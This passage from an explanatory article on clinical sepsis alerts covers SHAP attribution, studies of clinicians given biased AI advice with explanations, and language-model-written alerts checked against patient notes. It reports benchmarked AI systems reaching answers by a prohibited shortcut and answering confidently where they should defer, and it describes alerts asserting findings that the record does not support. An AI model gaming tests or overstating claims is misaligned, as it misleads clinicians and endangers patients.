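| Full record | On request | Every input with its times, origin and corrections; the model version; how the software filled in missing values; a link to the model documentation |

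CDS Hooks cards already have room for most of this. The summary can be up to 140 characters long, and the one above has 111. The decisive values would fit in the card's detail field. According to HAPI FHIR, record systems may hide that field behind a link if the card is not urgent, so a vendor should mark a sepsis card as urgent to keep the values in view. The full record could open in a separate application, which the standard also supports.

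Some current products show part of the upper layers. COMPOSER's alert includes the top reasons for the model's output. The TREWS application summarizes clinical factors that may have contributed to the alert, though it is unclear from FDA's summary whether each factor is shown with a time. Adding times should be fairly easy where the record system already stores them with the measurements.

Identifying the decisive values is harder. Ranking values by their effect on the score would probably leave out the woman's creatinine, because a normal value does little to raise a risk score. The most important gap in her data would then be visible only in the full record. The display needs a second rule that shows important inputs if they are old, late, missing or corrected, whatever their rank.

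That rule needs limits because few patients have had every test that a large model can use, and a missing creatinine would be hard to notice in a list of dozens of trivial gaps. The hospital's sepsis team could choose a short list of the most important inputs, such as blood pressure and the main measures of organ function, and set an age limit for each. For example, an alert might include a warning about a two-hour-old blood pressure but not about a white-cell count of the same age.

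A mistyped value could still go unnoticed, because it may be recent, complete and plausible, so the display puts the earlier blood pressure in brackets beside the latest one. A sudden jump between the two readings shows the nurse which one to repeat, although it does not prove that either is wrong.

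## Explaining why an alert fired

A layered display needs a way to choose which values to show on the alert itself. Most lists of contributing factors come from feature attribution, a family of methods that assign each input a share of a patient's score. A good list can help a nurse see which measurement to repeat, such as the pulse. In experiments, however, clinicians have liked explanations more than they have benefited from them, and there is little evidence that explanations help them reject wrong advice.

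### Shapley values

Two methods dominate in practice, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of prediction models in heart surgery. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model that approximates the complex one near a single patient's values. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides the difference between the patient's score and a reference score among the model's inputs, using a formula from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

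The contribution of input *i*, written φᵢ, is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that does not include *i*, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the score calculated from only the patient's values for S. The sum runs over every possible S, including the empty set. Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so the software fills them in with values from reference patients. The calculation is equivalent to adding the patient's values one at a time, recording how much each one changes the score, and averaging each input's changes over every possible order.

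Suppose that the model behind the surgical patient's score of 0.71 had only three inputs. These invented scores show what it would return as the software learned more of his values:

| Values known | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.11 |
| Temperature | 0.21 |
| Pulse | 0.26 |
| Lactate | 0.23 |
| Temperature and pulse | 0.46 |
| Temperature and lactate | 0.37 |
| Pulse and lactate | 0.44 |
| All three | 0.71 |

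With three inputs, the formula gives a weight of ⅓ to the change when an input comes first, ⅙ to each of the two ways it can come second, and ⅓ to the change when it comes last. For the pulse:

φ(pulse) = ⅓(0.26 − 0.11) + ⅙(0.46 − 0.21) + ⅙(0.44 − 0.23) + ⅓(0.71 − 0.37) = 0.24

The same calculation gives 0.18 each for temperature and lactate. The three contributions add up to 0.60, the difference between the reference score of 0.11 and the man's score of 0.71. His nurse might see "Main factors: pulse +0.24, temperature +0.18, lactate +0.18".

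Three inputs require eight scores, and each additional input doubles that number. Sepsis ImmunoScore, with 22 inputs, would require about 4.2 million scores per patient, and TREWS, with 115, about 4 × 10³⁴. Programs therefore estimate the contributions from a sample of combinations or use shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model. The heart surgery review warns that such explanations can be unstable, so two methods may produce different lists for the same patient.

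### What a contribution leaves out

A Shapley value describes how the model calculated the score but doesn't explain why the man's recorded pulse is high. His pulse contributes 0.24 whether it was raised by infection or bleeding, or an assistant typed 118 instead of 88. *To explain or not to explain?*, a discussion of explanations in clinical software, warns that clinicians may mistake a correlation in the model for a cause. *Contributions of Artificial Intelligence to Decision Making in Nursing*, a review, is more hopeful, reporting that SHAP lets nurses adjust their interventions to the risks that the AI identifies. A nurse who took that literally might give the man a drug to slow his heart, which would lower his score but leave an infection untreated.

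An input's contribution also doesn't show what the score would be without that input. A nurse who finds that the pulse was really 88 might subtract the pulse's contribution of 0.24 from the score of 0.71 and get 0.47. If 88 is close to the reference pulse, the model would instead return 0.37, the score for temperature and lactate alone. The figures differ because the inputs reinforce one another in this model, and the Shapley value averages over cases in which they do and cases in which they don't. Both figures are below the alert threshold of 0.60, but if the original score were higher, they could fall on opposite sides of it. A button that recalculated the score without the doubtful value would help the nurse more than the list of contributions.

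The contributions also depend on the reference patients. Suppose the hospital keeps the same model but replaces the average patient's pulse with the faster pulse typical two days after bowel surgery. The score rises from 0.11 to 0.20 with none of the man's own values, from 0.21 to 0.36 with only his temperature, from 0.23 to 0.35 with only his lactate, and from 0.37 to 0.56 with both. The scores that include his own pulse stay the same.

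| | Reference: average pulse | Reference: pulse after bowel surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Pulse | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| Temperature | +0.18 | +0.21 |
| Lactate | +0.18 | +0.20 |
| Final score | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The pulse drops from first place to last, although the patient, the model and the score are unchanged. Neither list is wrong, because one compares him with patients in general and the other with patients who have just had the same operation. A surgical nurse would probably make the second comparison herself, but she has to guess which one a list uses if it doesn't name its reference group.

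Credit becomes arbitrary when two inputs carry the same information. The next version of the model might receive the man's heart rate from both a finger probe and an electrocardiogram, each reading 118. If the model weights them equally, each gets about 0.12, and a list of the top two factors would show only temperature and lactate. If training put all the weight on the finger probe, the probe would get the full 0.24 and the electrocardiogram would get nothing. Either weighting gives a patient the same score as long as the two devices agree. Hospital records contain many overlapping measurements, such as different blood pressure figures, so an input's absence from the list is weak evidence that it did not matter.

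### Abnormal values and withheld scores

Software can also show the nurse which of the patient's values are outside the normal range. This display needs no attribution method or reference group, only the limits she already knows. For the man on the surgical ward, it would show the same three values as the SHAP list. But it would miss combinations of small changes within the normal range that a model can detect.

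COMPOSER, the San Diego model, instead withholds the score when a patient's data differ too much from the cases it was trained on. It measures this difference with a technique called conformal prediction. Shashikumar and colleagues developed and tested the model on the records of 515,720 patients in two US health systems.

The displays catch different errors:

| Problem | List of contributing factors | Abnormal values | Withheld score |
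|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse mistyped as 118 | Pulse near the top, so she may repeat it | Pulse marked high, so she may repeat it | Unlikely, because 118 is plausible |
| Surgeon's culture order raised the score | The order may appear in the list | Nothing, because an order has no normal range | Unlikely, because such orders are common |
| Creatinine filled in with a normal value | Probably absent, because it hardly raised the score | Absent | Possible if many inputs are missing |
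| Several small changes within normal limits | The changes may appear | Nothing | Unlikely |
| Patient unlike those in the training data | A list that looks no different from any other | The usual abnormal values | Likely |

A factor list is most useful when an alert is circular. If "blood culture ordered 14:30" heads the list, the nurse can see that the alert mainly reflects the surgeon's own suspicion of infection. When the software withholds a score, it protects her from a calculation she could not have judged, but she has to know that the score was withheld, or she may take the absence of an alert as a sign of low risk.

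COMPOSER can withhold a score, and it lists the top reasons for an alert. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* links the model's introduction in two emergency departments to a 17% relative reduction in in-hospital sepsis deaths. That figure comes from a quality-improvement project that introduced the whole system at once, so it cannot show how much the explanations contributed, if anything.

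### Explanations beside wrong advice

In the largest of the experiments on deliberately wrong advice, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The descriptions included examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians then estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

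The participants assessed two patients without help, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then assessed six more with a model's predictions, which came from a standard model for three patients and a deliberately biased model for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see image-based explanations as well.

| Model | Change in accuracy without explanation | Change in accuracy with explanation |
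|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

With the biased model, explanations recovered 2.3 percentage points of the loss. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so explanations might do slight harm, do nothing or recover more than half of the loss. The result is discouraging because the fault was so visible. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A written list might work better, because the words "blood culture ordered" are easier to interpret than a highlighted patch on an X-ray, but the trial did not test one.

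Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested a simple ranking of features as an explanation. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe doses of two drugs for 16 patients each. For each patient, the doctors saw either an AI suggestion, an AI suggestion with an explanation, the doses that other doctors had prescribed, or nothing extra. The AI suggestion significantly shifted their prescriptions, but adding an explanation did not shift them further. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful were no more likely to be influenced by them, so a hospital cannot find out whether explanations work by asking staff whether they like them.

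In other groups, explanations brought the same small gain or none. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the image regions behind each prediction raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 inexperienced medical students. Misleading AI explanations significantly reduced their diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

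*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for the possibility that a persuasive explanation creates unwarranted trust even when the advice is wrong. The students' results fit that description, but Jabbour and colleagues' results do not, because accuracy with the biased model was slightly higher with explanations than without. Whether explanations actively mislead may depend on how much the user already knows and whether the explanation is a fluent argument or a picture. Neither set of results gives a hospital reason to expect that a list of factors will prevent nurses from acting on false alerts.

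### Sepsis advice in intensive care

Three studies from overlapping research teams look more closely at what clinicians do with AI advice on sepsis treatment. All three concern the choice of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), which comes after an alert would fire.

In the earliest study, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four patients from a research database. Each clinician made one decision without AI, one with a plain-text recommendation, one with a recommendation and a SHAP chart of five factors, and one with a chart of alternative treatments. The researchers chose moments when the AI's recommendation differed from what most clinicians had done.

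Compared with plain text, the SHAP chart raised clinicians' ratings of the AI's usefulness by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.43) and of its effect on their confidence by 1.08 points (0.51 to 1.66). But they chose exactly the recommended treatment about 42% of the time in every format, compared with 33% when they had not seen the recommendation. Each format covered only 24 decisions, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The study also had no agreed correct answers, so it cannot show whether anyone rejected bad advice for good reasons.

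The chart had another weakness that some alerts share. The model sorted patients into 750 groups and then recommended a treatment for each group, but SHAP explained only the sorting. One clinician had expected central venous pressure to drive the advice, found blood urea nitrogen on the chart instead, and tried to guess the connection. That effort went into understanding the software and revealed nothing new about the patient. Eleven of the 24 said their next step would be to gather evidence at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. One said such a test gives better data than the algorithm has.

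#### Cues that prompt a second look

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied which pieces of AI information change how clinicians think, whether or not they accept a recommendation. They first joined six intensive-care teams on morning rounds in four hospitals and interviewed members afterwards. They then asked 25 fellows, doctors in specialist training, to think aloud about four complex sepsis cases. Each fellow worked on one case without AI and the other three with different displays.

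A single model supplied all the displays by finding the 100 past patients most similar to the current one. From these it produced eight kinds of cue, including risk scores, treatments other clinicians had chosen and recommended plans. Two cues described the patient. "Consistent features" showed up to three characteristics the patient shared most closely with similar cases, much like an ordinary feature explanation. "Unusual features" showed how the patient differed from those cases.

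The unusual features led clinicians to check further. For one woman, the cue flagged a history of heart-valve disease, which is a reason not to give much fluid, although her latest heart scan showed no current disease. Four of the five fellows who saw this cue looked for other evidence to resolve the contradiction and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six who treated her without AI gave more than a litre. The researchers observed no influence from the consistent features.

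These counts come from a handful of doctors and one patient, and the study did not score the decisions against an expert standard, so we don't know whether the extra fluid was right. But the contrast suggests that an alert would use its space better by showing what is unusual about the patient for that score. A nurse would expect to find "pulse, temperature, lactate" behind any sepsis warning, whereas "Unusual for this score: bowel surgery two days ago" would give her another possible cause to consider.

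Information on the screen can also influence people's decisions without persuading them. For one patient, every display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Twelve of the 19 fellows who saw a display considered giving them, compared with one of the six who saw none, and nine of the 12 went ahead. An alert that names a treatment may have a similar effect on the doctor the nurse calls, even if the alert is false.

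Some participants also wanted to form their own impression of a patient before looking at unusual features, and valued those features most when the patient was failing to improve. A doctor on one of the hospital teams wanted AI that could interrupt habitual thinking and force a pause. Both wishes are easier to meet for an intensive care team that may discuss a patient every morning than for a nurse who first learns of the problem from the alert.

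#### A trial of three kinds of advice

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered experiment, is the largest of the three studies. It shows how physicians handle sepsis advice that is often wrong, but it did not compare advice with and without a list of factors.

The researchers first tested their model on the records of 6,928 patients with probable sepsis, using a statistical method that estimates how patients would have fared under a different treatment policy. Overall, the model's policy scored 2.97 points better than the original clinicians' decisions (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). The advantage disappeared among patients for whom the plausible treatments varied widely (−1.43, interval −4.21 to 1.83), who are the patients about whom a doctor would most want advice.

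The experiment then used six such complex cases. Between October and December 2025, 228 US critical-care physicians each treated four to six of them, one without AI and the rest with it. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. A panel of five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment, and the main outcome was how often physicians chose a top-rated one.

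| Information shown | Top-rated treatment chosen | Expected result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did better than those who saw options to avoid (adjusted odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 1.39 to 3.12). The preregistered analysis, which used the full range of expert ratings, gave a smaller difference (odds ratio 1.46, interval 1.10 to 1.95). No format was significantly better than no AI. The single recommendation came closest (odds ratio 1.69), but the result was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.077).

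The gap between 56.3% and 31.8% is surprising because the physicians who saw the poor recommendations did far better than the quality of those recommendations would suggest. To find out how, Sivaraman and colleagues arranged the treatments on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other, and counted how often physicians chose a plan one step away from the AI's. When the recommendation was good, physicians who saw it chose a neighbouring plan 21.3% of the time, compared with 48.7% for unaided physicians. When it was poor, they did so 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5%. This increase was not significant on its own, but the difference between the two shifts was. When the recommendation was poor, neighbouring plans were also top-rated much more often than plans further away.

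The physicians seem to have used bad advice as a starting point and corrected it, but not reliably. Those who saw a recommendation chose exactly that treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. The researchers added the analysis of neighbouring plans after collecting the data, so it needs a fresh test. One of them, Suchi Saria, holds a leadership position and equity in Bayesian Health, which sells TREWS.

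The most direct format, a single recommendation, may have worked best because it made physicians think harder about the case. Seven physicians wrote that the AI had this effect, and five of them had seen a single recommendation. Some who saw several options found them confusing or frustrating. The researchers suggest showing the most direct information first and letting users open the rest, as a layered alert does.

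An alert leaves less room for correction than a choice between 14 or more treatments, because the nurse either escalates or does not. Her one intermediate step is to repeat the doubtful measurement and examine the patient before deciding. An explanation that made these checks quicker would be useful even if it never changed her opinion of the software. The trial could not test this because its physicians worked from written cases, with no patient to examine. They took a median of 106 seconds per decision.

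### Evidence from nurses

In an experiment reported in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) evaluated three AI tools for recognising imminent emergencies, including combinations of recommendations and explanations. The participants, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, were closer to the people who receive sepsis alerts. They monitored patients remotely and judged how likely each was to need urgent care.

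According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings*, accurate AI predictions improved participants' performance by 50–60%. When the prediction was most wrong, performance worsened by more than 100%, even when the explanatory data shown with it did not support the prediction. Nearly all the participants were students, mostly undergraduates, so experienced nurses might resist wrong predictions better. For a hospital that plans to rely on explanations as a safeguard, this is still the most worrying result, because it concerns monitoring and emergencies rather than X-rays.

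In studies that ask staff what they want, they ask for more than attribution. An oncology nurse in *Perception of AI Symptom Models in Oncology Nursing* wanted to know the reason for the alert and the patient's earlier trend. Cardiovascular staff in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* preferred SHAP to two other kinds of explanation for an early-warning prototype, but no single kind met all their needs, and they favoured a layered combination. The professionals in *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* suggested that alerts include an explanation of their content. They also named outside validation and direct experience with a system as reasons to trust it.

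The request for a trend is well founded. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) describes two patients, one declining and one recovering, whose data match at a single moment. A model given only the data from that moment makes the same prediction for both, and a SHAP list would also be identical. Showing earlier readings beside the current ones would let staff quickly tell the two patients apart.

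None of these physician studies compared a list of factors with the raw values and their times. Participants had the patient's data in front of them whether or not they saw an explanation, so the studies measured what an explanation adds to good data. On a ward, the nurse may not have looked at the data until the alert arrived. The errors in the studies were also in the AI's advice, not in the patient's record. A useful experiment would give nurses identical alerts, some with a SHAP list and some with the same values, their times and the previous readings. Researchers would plant a mistyped pulse or a six-hour-old temperature in some of the alerts, then record how many of these problems the nurses found and how long they took.

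*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes another test that a hospital could use. Its developers shuffled the contributions in an explanation so that they no longer matched the right inputs, then showed it to clinicians choosing insulin doses without telling them it had been altered. If nurses respond to a shuffled list as they do to a genuine one, they are not using its contents.

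### Explanation or validation

Results like these support Ghassemi and colleagues' 2021 argument that explanations of individual predictions give false reassurance and that hospitals should rely on rigorous validation instead. *To explain or not to explain?* sets out the reasoning. Health professionals care more about whether information comes from a trustworthy source than about how it was produced, so a system's measured performance matters more than its ability to explain its predictions. An explanation may also make a wrong prediction harder to recognise. Similarly, Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) argued in the editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* that an explanation can be persuasive and still give little evidence that the prediction is dependable.

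This argument is right about choosing a product. Only a comparison with real outcomes, not a list of factors, could have revealed that the first Epic model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in Michigan. A committee that saw sensible-looking explanations in a demonstration might have bought the model with more confidence.

Validation measures a model's performance across a population, so a nurse cannot rely on it alone to confirm an alert about one patient. If someone mistyped the patient's pulse, even a model with excellent validation results could raise a false alert. Better validation cannot prevent this, because the error is in data that did not exist when the developers tested the model.

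But the reply supports showing source data more strongly than it supports feature attribution. A SHAP list headed by "pulse" gives the nurse a reason to check that value first, but she finds the typing error only when she sees the earlier readings or takes the pulse again. Attribution therefore helps staff decide which values to check first, but it should not be their only reason to believe an alert.

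The explanation then needs validating too. Developers usually measure the model's accuracy, but the experiments by Jabbour and colleagues and by Morey and colleagues show that this can differ greatly from the accuracy of the people using the model. A hospital could also ask a vendor how many false alerts and how many true alerts nurses dismiss, with and without the explanation. If nurses dismissed more of both with the explanation, they would only have learned to distrust alerts in general.

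## Alerts written by language models

A factor list or provenance table describes numbers, and a nurse can look up each one. When a language model writes the alert, the nurse gets prose, and the evidence for it is a passage in the clinical notes. This introduces new kinds of error, which read as fluently as correct statements. A mistyped pulse is in the record, but a language model can write that a patient is confused when nobody has recorded any confusion. It can also wrongly claim that one true fact caused another.

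Developers accept this risk because notes record things that vital signs don't show, such as pus in a wound or a doctor's reason for attributing a fast pulse to alcohol withdrawal.

### COMPOSER's language-model version

The San Diego system COMPOSER-LLM uses the notes to decide whether a doubtful score deserves an alert. If the score from the original model exceeds 0.75, the alert goes out whatever the notes contain. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes what happens to scores between 0.5 and 0.75:

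1. The software cuts the patient's notes since admission into overlapping chunks of 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).
2. For each of about 50 signs and findings, such as fever or low urine output, it retrieves the five chunks most similar to the query.
3. The language model answers yes or no to whether the sign is present and adds a "concise justification". It does this three times, and the majority answer stands.
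4. A formula converts the answers into a likelihood for severe sepsis and for 18 conditions that can resemble it, including heart failure and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung).
5. The alert goes out if severe sepsis ranks among the five likeliest conditions and the model has also found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

The formula is Bayes' theorem, where D is a condition:

P(D | signs) = P(D) × P(sign₁ | D) × … × P(signₘ | D) ÷ P(signs)

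Because the formula multiplies probabilities, a single misread note can change the result substantially. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of patients with sepsis and 15% of those with pulmonary embolism have a fever. A wrong "yes" for fever would then multiply the odds of sepsis relative to embolism by four.

The developers compared the two versions on past records from October to December 2023. They then ran both on live data in May and June 2024 without showing staff the alerts.

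| | COMPOSER, 2023 | COMPOSER-LLM, 2023 | COMPOSER, 2024 | COMPOSER-LLM, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 72.9% | 72.1% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| PPV | 22.6% | 52.9% | 25.1% | 58.2% |
| False alarms per patient-hour | 0.037 | 0.0087 | 0.034 | 0.0086 |

The language model removed about three-quarters of the false alarms with almost no loss of sensitivity. When the developers used the model on its own, asking it whether the notes showed sepsis, sensitivity fell to 34.4% and positive predictive value to 35.1%.

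The PPV of 58.2% is not comparable with the 19% for TREWS, partly because the San Diego test included only patients whose score had exceeded 0.5 at some point. Of those in the 2024 group, 18.4% had sepsis, compared with 3% in the TREWS test. The San Diego test also had a lenient rule for counting false alerts. An alert could go out with sepsis ranked fifth, but for a patient without sepsis it counted as false only if sepsis ranked first.

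Two of the study's authors reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of those patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. The study presents this as a sign that even the false alarms were useful. However, the software had to find such a suspicion before it could send an alert for a middling score, which partly explains the result. If the suspicion comes from a doctor's note, such an alert may also just repeat what the doctor already suspected.

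The system went live in August 2024. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), a conference abstract, compares the next eight months with the preceding 20. Clinicians answered "no infection suspected" to 18–22% of alerts, down from 25–30%. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 to 112 minutes, but the change was not significant. The abstract reports 2,539 alerts in the earlier period and 1,978 in the later one, or about 127 and 247 a month. If those counts are complete, staff rejected a smaller share of alerts but a larger number each month. The counts may be incomplete, since Boussina and colleagues had counted 235 alerts a month from the original system.

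All these figures concern whether the alerts were right. A justification could still misquote the notes behind a correct alert.

### Linking a claim to a passage

VeriFact, a research system from Stanford, checks summaries of hospital stays by tracing each claim to the patient's own notes (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025).

To split a text, a language model rewrites it as short claims that each state one fact. This is necessary because one sentence can contain a true claim and a false one. *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) calls splitting a core component of checking facts in clinical text, but it can introduce errors. When one summary listed several tests and then several conditions that they had ruled out, VeriFact extracted the claim that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eyes, which such a scan cannot show. Splitting also removes context,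 and *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) reports that a system matched sentences to their evidence better when it had the whole answer paragraph.

The software retrieves passages from the record that resemble the claim in meaning or wording, and another model reorders them. The number of retrieved facts affected VeriFact's accuracy more than any other setting. The best versions retrieved 50 facts per claim from the whole record, not just the current stay, and accuracy was still rising at 50 facts.

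**Judgement.** A language model compares the claim with the retrieved facts and chooses one of three verdicts. The study's dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), defines them. "Supported" means the record fully supports the claim, "Not Supported" means the record contradicts the claim or only partly supports it, and "Not Addressed" means the record does not mention the matter.

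Scout, a record-search tool at Duke University's hospitals, attaches a citation to every claim it writes. Selecting a citation opens an "evidence card" with the source note or data point (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*). Scout answers questions about a patient's record and does not diagnose, but a sepsis alert could use the same kind of card.

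### A warning with three claims

In another invented case, an 80-year-old woman is recovering from a hip operation. At 16:00 her nurse, who started work an hour ago, receives this warning: "High risk of sepsis: the hip wound is leaking pus and a urinary catheter is in place. She has been confused since this morning."

| Claim | What the record contains | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The hip wound is leaking pus | Nurse, 13:30 today: "Pus at lower end of hip wound, swab sent" | Supported |
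| A urinary catheter is in place | Doctor, 08:15 today: "Urinary catheter in place", copied from yesterday's note. Nurse, 10:40 today: "Catheter out, passing urine" | Outdated |
| She has been confused since this morning | Nurse, 12:00 today: "Daughter worried about confusion. Patient alert, knows date and place" | Unsupported |

Without links, the three claims look equally reliable. The false one is also the most alarming, because new confusion can mean that sepsis is affecting the brain. The nurse might well repeat it to the doctor on the phone.

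With a link to the 12:00 note, she can see in a few seconds that the claim is wrong. The claim about the catheter is harder to check, because a link to the 08:15 note would seem to confirm it, since a doctor wrote exactly those words today. She would discover the error only if she looked at the patient or if the software had also searched for later passages that contradict the claim. A linking system for alerts should therefore look for contradictions as well as support, and show the newest relevant passage even when an older one matches the wording better.

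The pus is real and is reason enough to call the doctor. Staff who checked the links would still call, but they would report only the pus and leave out the two wrong findings.

### When the passage is real but the claim is wrong

*VeriFact* gives an example of a false link between true facts. An AI-written summary stated that a man with a bile-duct infection was intubated (given a breathing tube) "due to worsening septic shock". According to the summary, he was in septic shock, and the notes confirm that he was intubated, but the nurses had written that the tube was for a procedure. A citation to their notes would open a passage about the intubation, and a hurried reader could easily miss that it gave a different reason. VeriFact marked the claim "Not Supported".

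Copied notes cause a different problem, because they look like independent confirmation. If a doctor pastes yesterday's text into today's note, the search finds two matching passages for a single observation. VeriFact also treats everything in the record as true, including errors corrected in a newer note. Chung and colleagues tried different ways of presenting the time of each fact, found none clearly better, and concluded that the judging model was insensitive to time markers. That is a serious weakness for sepsis alerts, where a finding from yesterday may be irrelevant today.

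Negations and family history are a risk because retrieval works by similarity. "No fever overnight" and "mother died of sepsis" closely resemble claims that the patient has a fever or sepsis, so a search will tend to return them, and the judging model has to correctly interpret the "no" or the "mother". Asking the model three times, as COMPOSER-LLM does, helps with random errors, but not if it misreads the phrase the same way each time.

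Links also don't show what the warning leaves out. If the woman's temperature rose during a blood transfusion, a reaction to the blood might explain it, but a warning that omitted the transfusion could still have a sound citation for every claim. VeriFact misses omissions too, because it checks only the text it is given. Omissions may now be more common than invented content. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* reports that users of a live tool at Stanford found some omissions and inaccuracies but rarely found invented content.

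### Measured accuracy

The best-known test of medical citations used web sources. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models 800 common medical questions and used their tool, SourceCheckup, to compare about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses contained something that the cited sources did not fully support. Even with web search, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, left about 30% of its individual statements unsupported. The tool is imperfect, and agreed with a consensus of three physicians 88% of the time in an earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024).

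Those models are old, and a hospital tool that searches one patient's record does not have to retrieve or recall web pages. But it can cite a passage that does not support the claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes three questions a reader should ask: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the intended action. The catheter note exists and supports the claim, but it is not adequate for the intended action.

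Tests on patient records also give mixed results. *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (2025) examined 28 systems that answered patients' questions about a hospital stay and cited sentences from the notes. Their citations had F1 scores from 20.2% to 62.3%. F1 combines the share of citations that are correct with the share of the correct sentences that the system cited. Even the best system therefore cited many wrong sentences, missed many correct ones, or did some of both.

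The newer figures for Scout are better. Yeh and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which a manual review of 187 Scout claims found no fabrications. With a sample that size, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.6%, and at that rate roughly one in 20 warnings with three claims each would contain a fabrication. "Fabricated" is also a narrow category that would not include the outdated catheter claim.

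A correct conclusion can also rest on poor evidence. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about real patient records, such as whether staff had followed a protocol, and required them to cite their evidence. The systems answered 65.3% to 76.1% correctly. Excluding correct answers reached by a prohibited shortcut lowered these scores by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points. Every system was also more likely to give a definite answer when it should have deferred than to defer when the record settled the question. In an alert, the same tendency would produce a confident statement where "not recorded" would be accurate.

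#### Can software check the claims first?

If a checker such as VeriFact were reliable, a hospital could delete unsupported claims before the nurse saw them. On single claims, VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' final verdicts 88.8% of the time, while individual clinicians agreed with one another at most 88.5% of the time. VeriFact had the easier comparison, because a majority verdict is less erratic than one clinician's opinion. Its headline figure of up to 92.7% agreement is for whole sentences, so it isn't comparable with the clinicians' 88.5%.

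Overall agreement is a weak test of a checker when most claims are true. In the summary of the man with the bile-duct infection, VeriFact classified 27 of 30 claims as supported. If those verdicts were right, a checker that approved every claim would have scored 90% while catching none of the three unsupported claims.

Clinicians also have difficulty identifying unsupported claims. When at least one of three clinicians had marked a claim in an AI-written summary "Not Supported", agreement was only 34%. This figure is low partly because it excludes claims that all three considered supported, but it still suggests that a nurse and a doctor could disagree about whether the same passage supports a warning. Automatic checking could usefully flag doubtful claims, but deleting them would sometimes remove a true finding. The nurse should see the source passage whether or not a claim is flagged.

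### Whether clinicians open the links

Few studies have directly counted how often clinicians open such links. The closest evidence comes from *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), in which eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. For some patients they had only the record, and for the others they also had an AI-written summary with references to the source notes.

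When the physicians had a summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of questions. They were right 88.0% of the time when they used the summary and 86.4% when they used only the record. That is reassuring about these summaries, which were mostly correct, but they contained no planted errors, so the study cannot show whether the physicians would have caught one. The physicians were more cautious on some topics, relying on the summary for about 83% of questions on past heart procedures but only 28% of those on reasons to avoid a particular heart drug.

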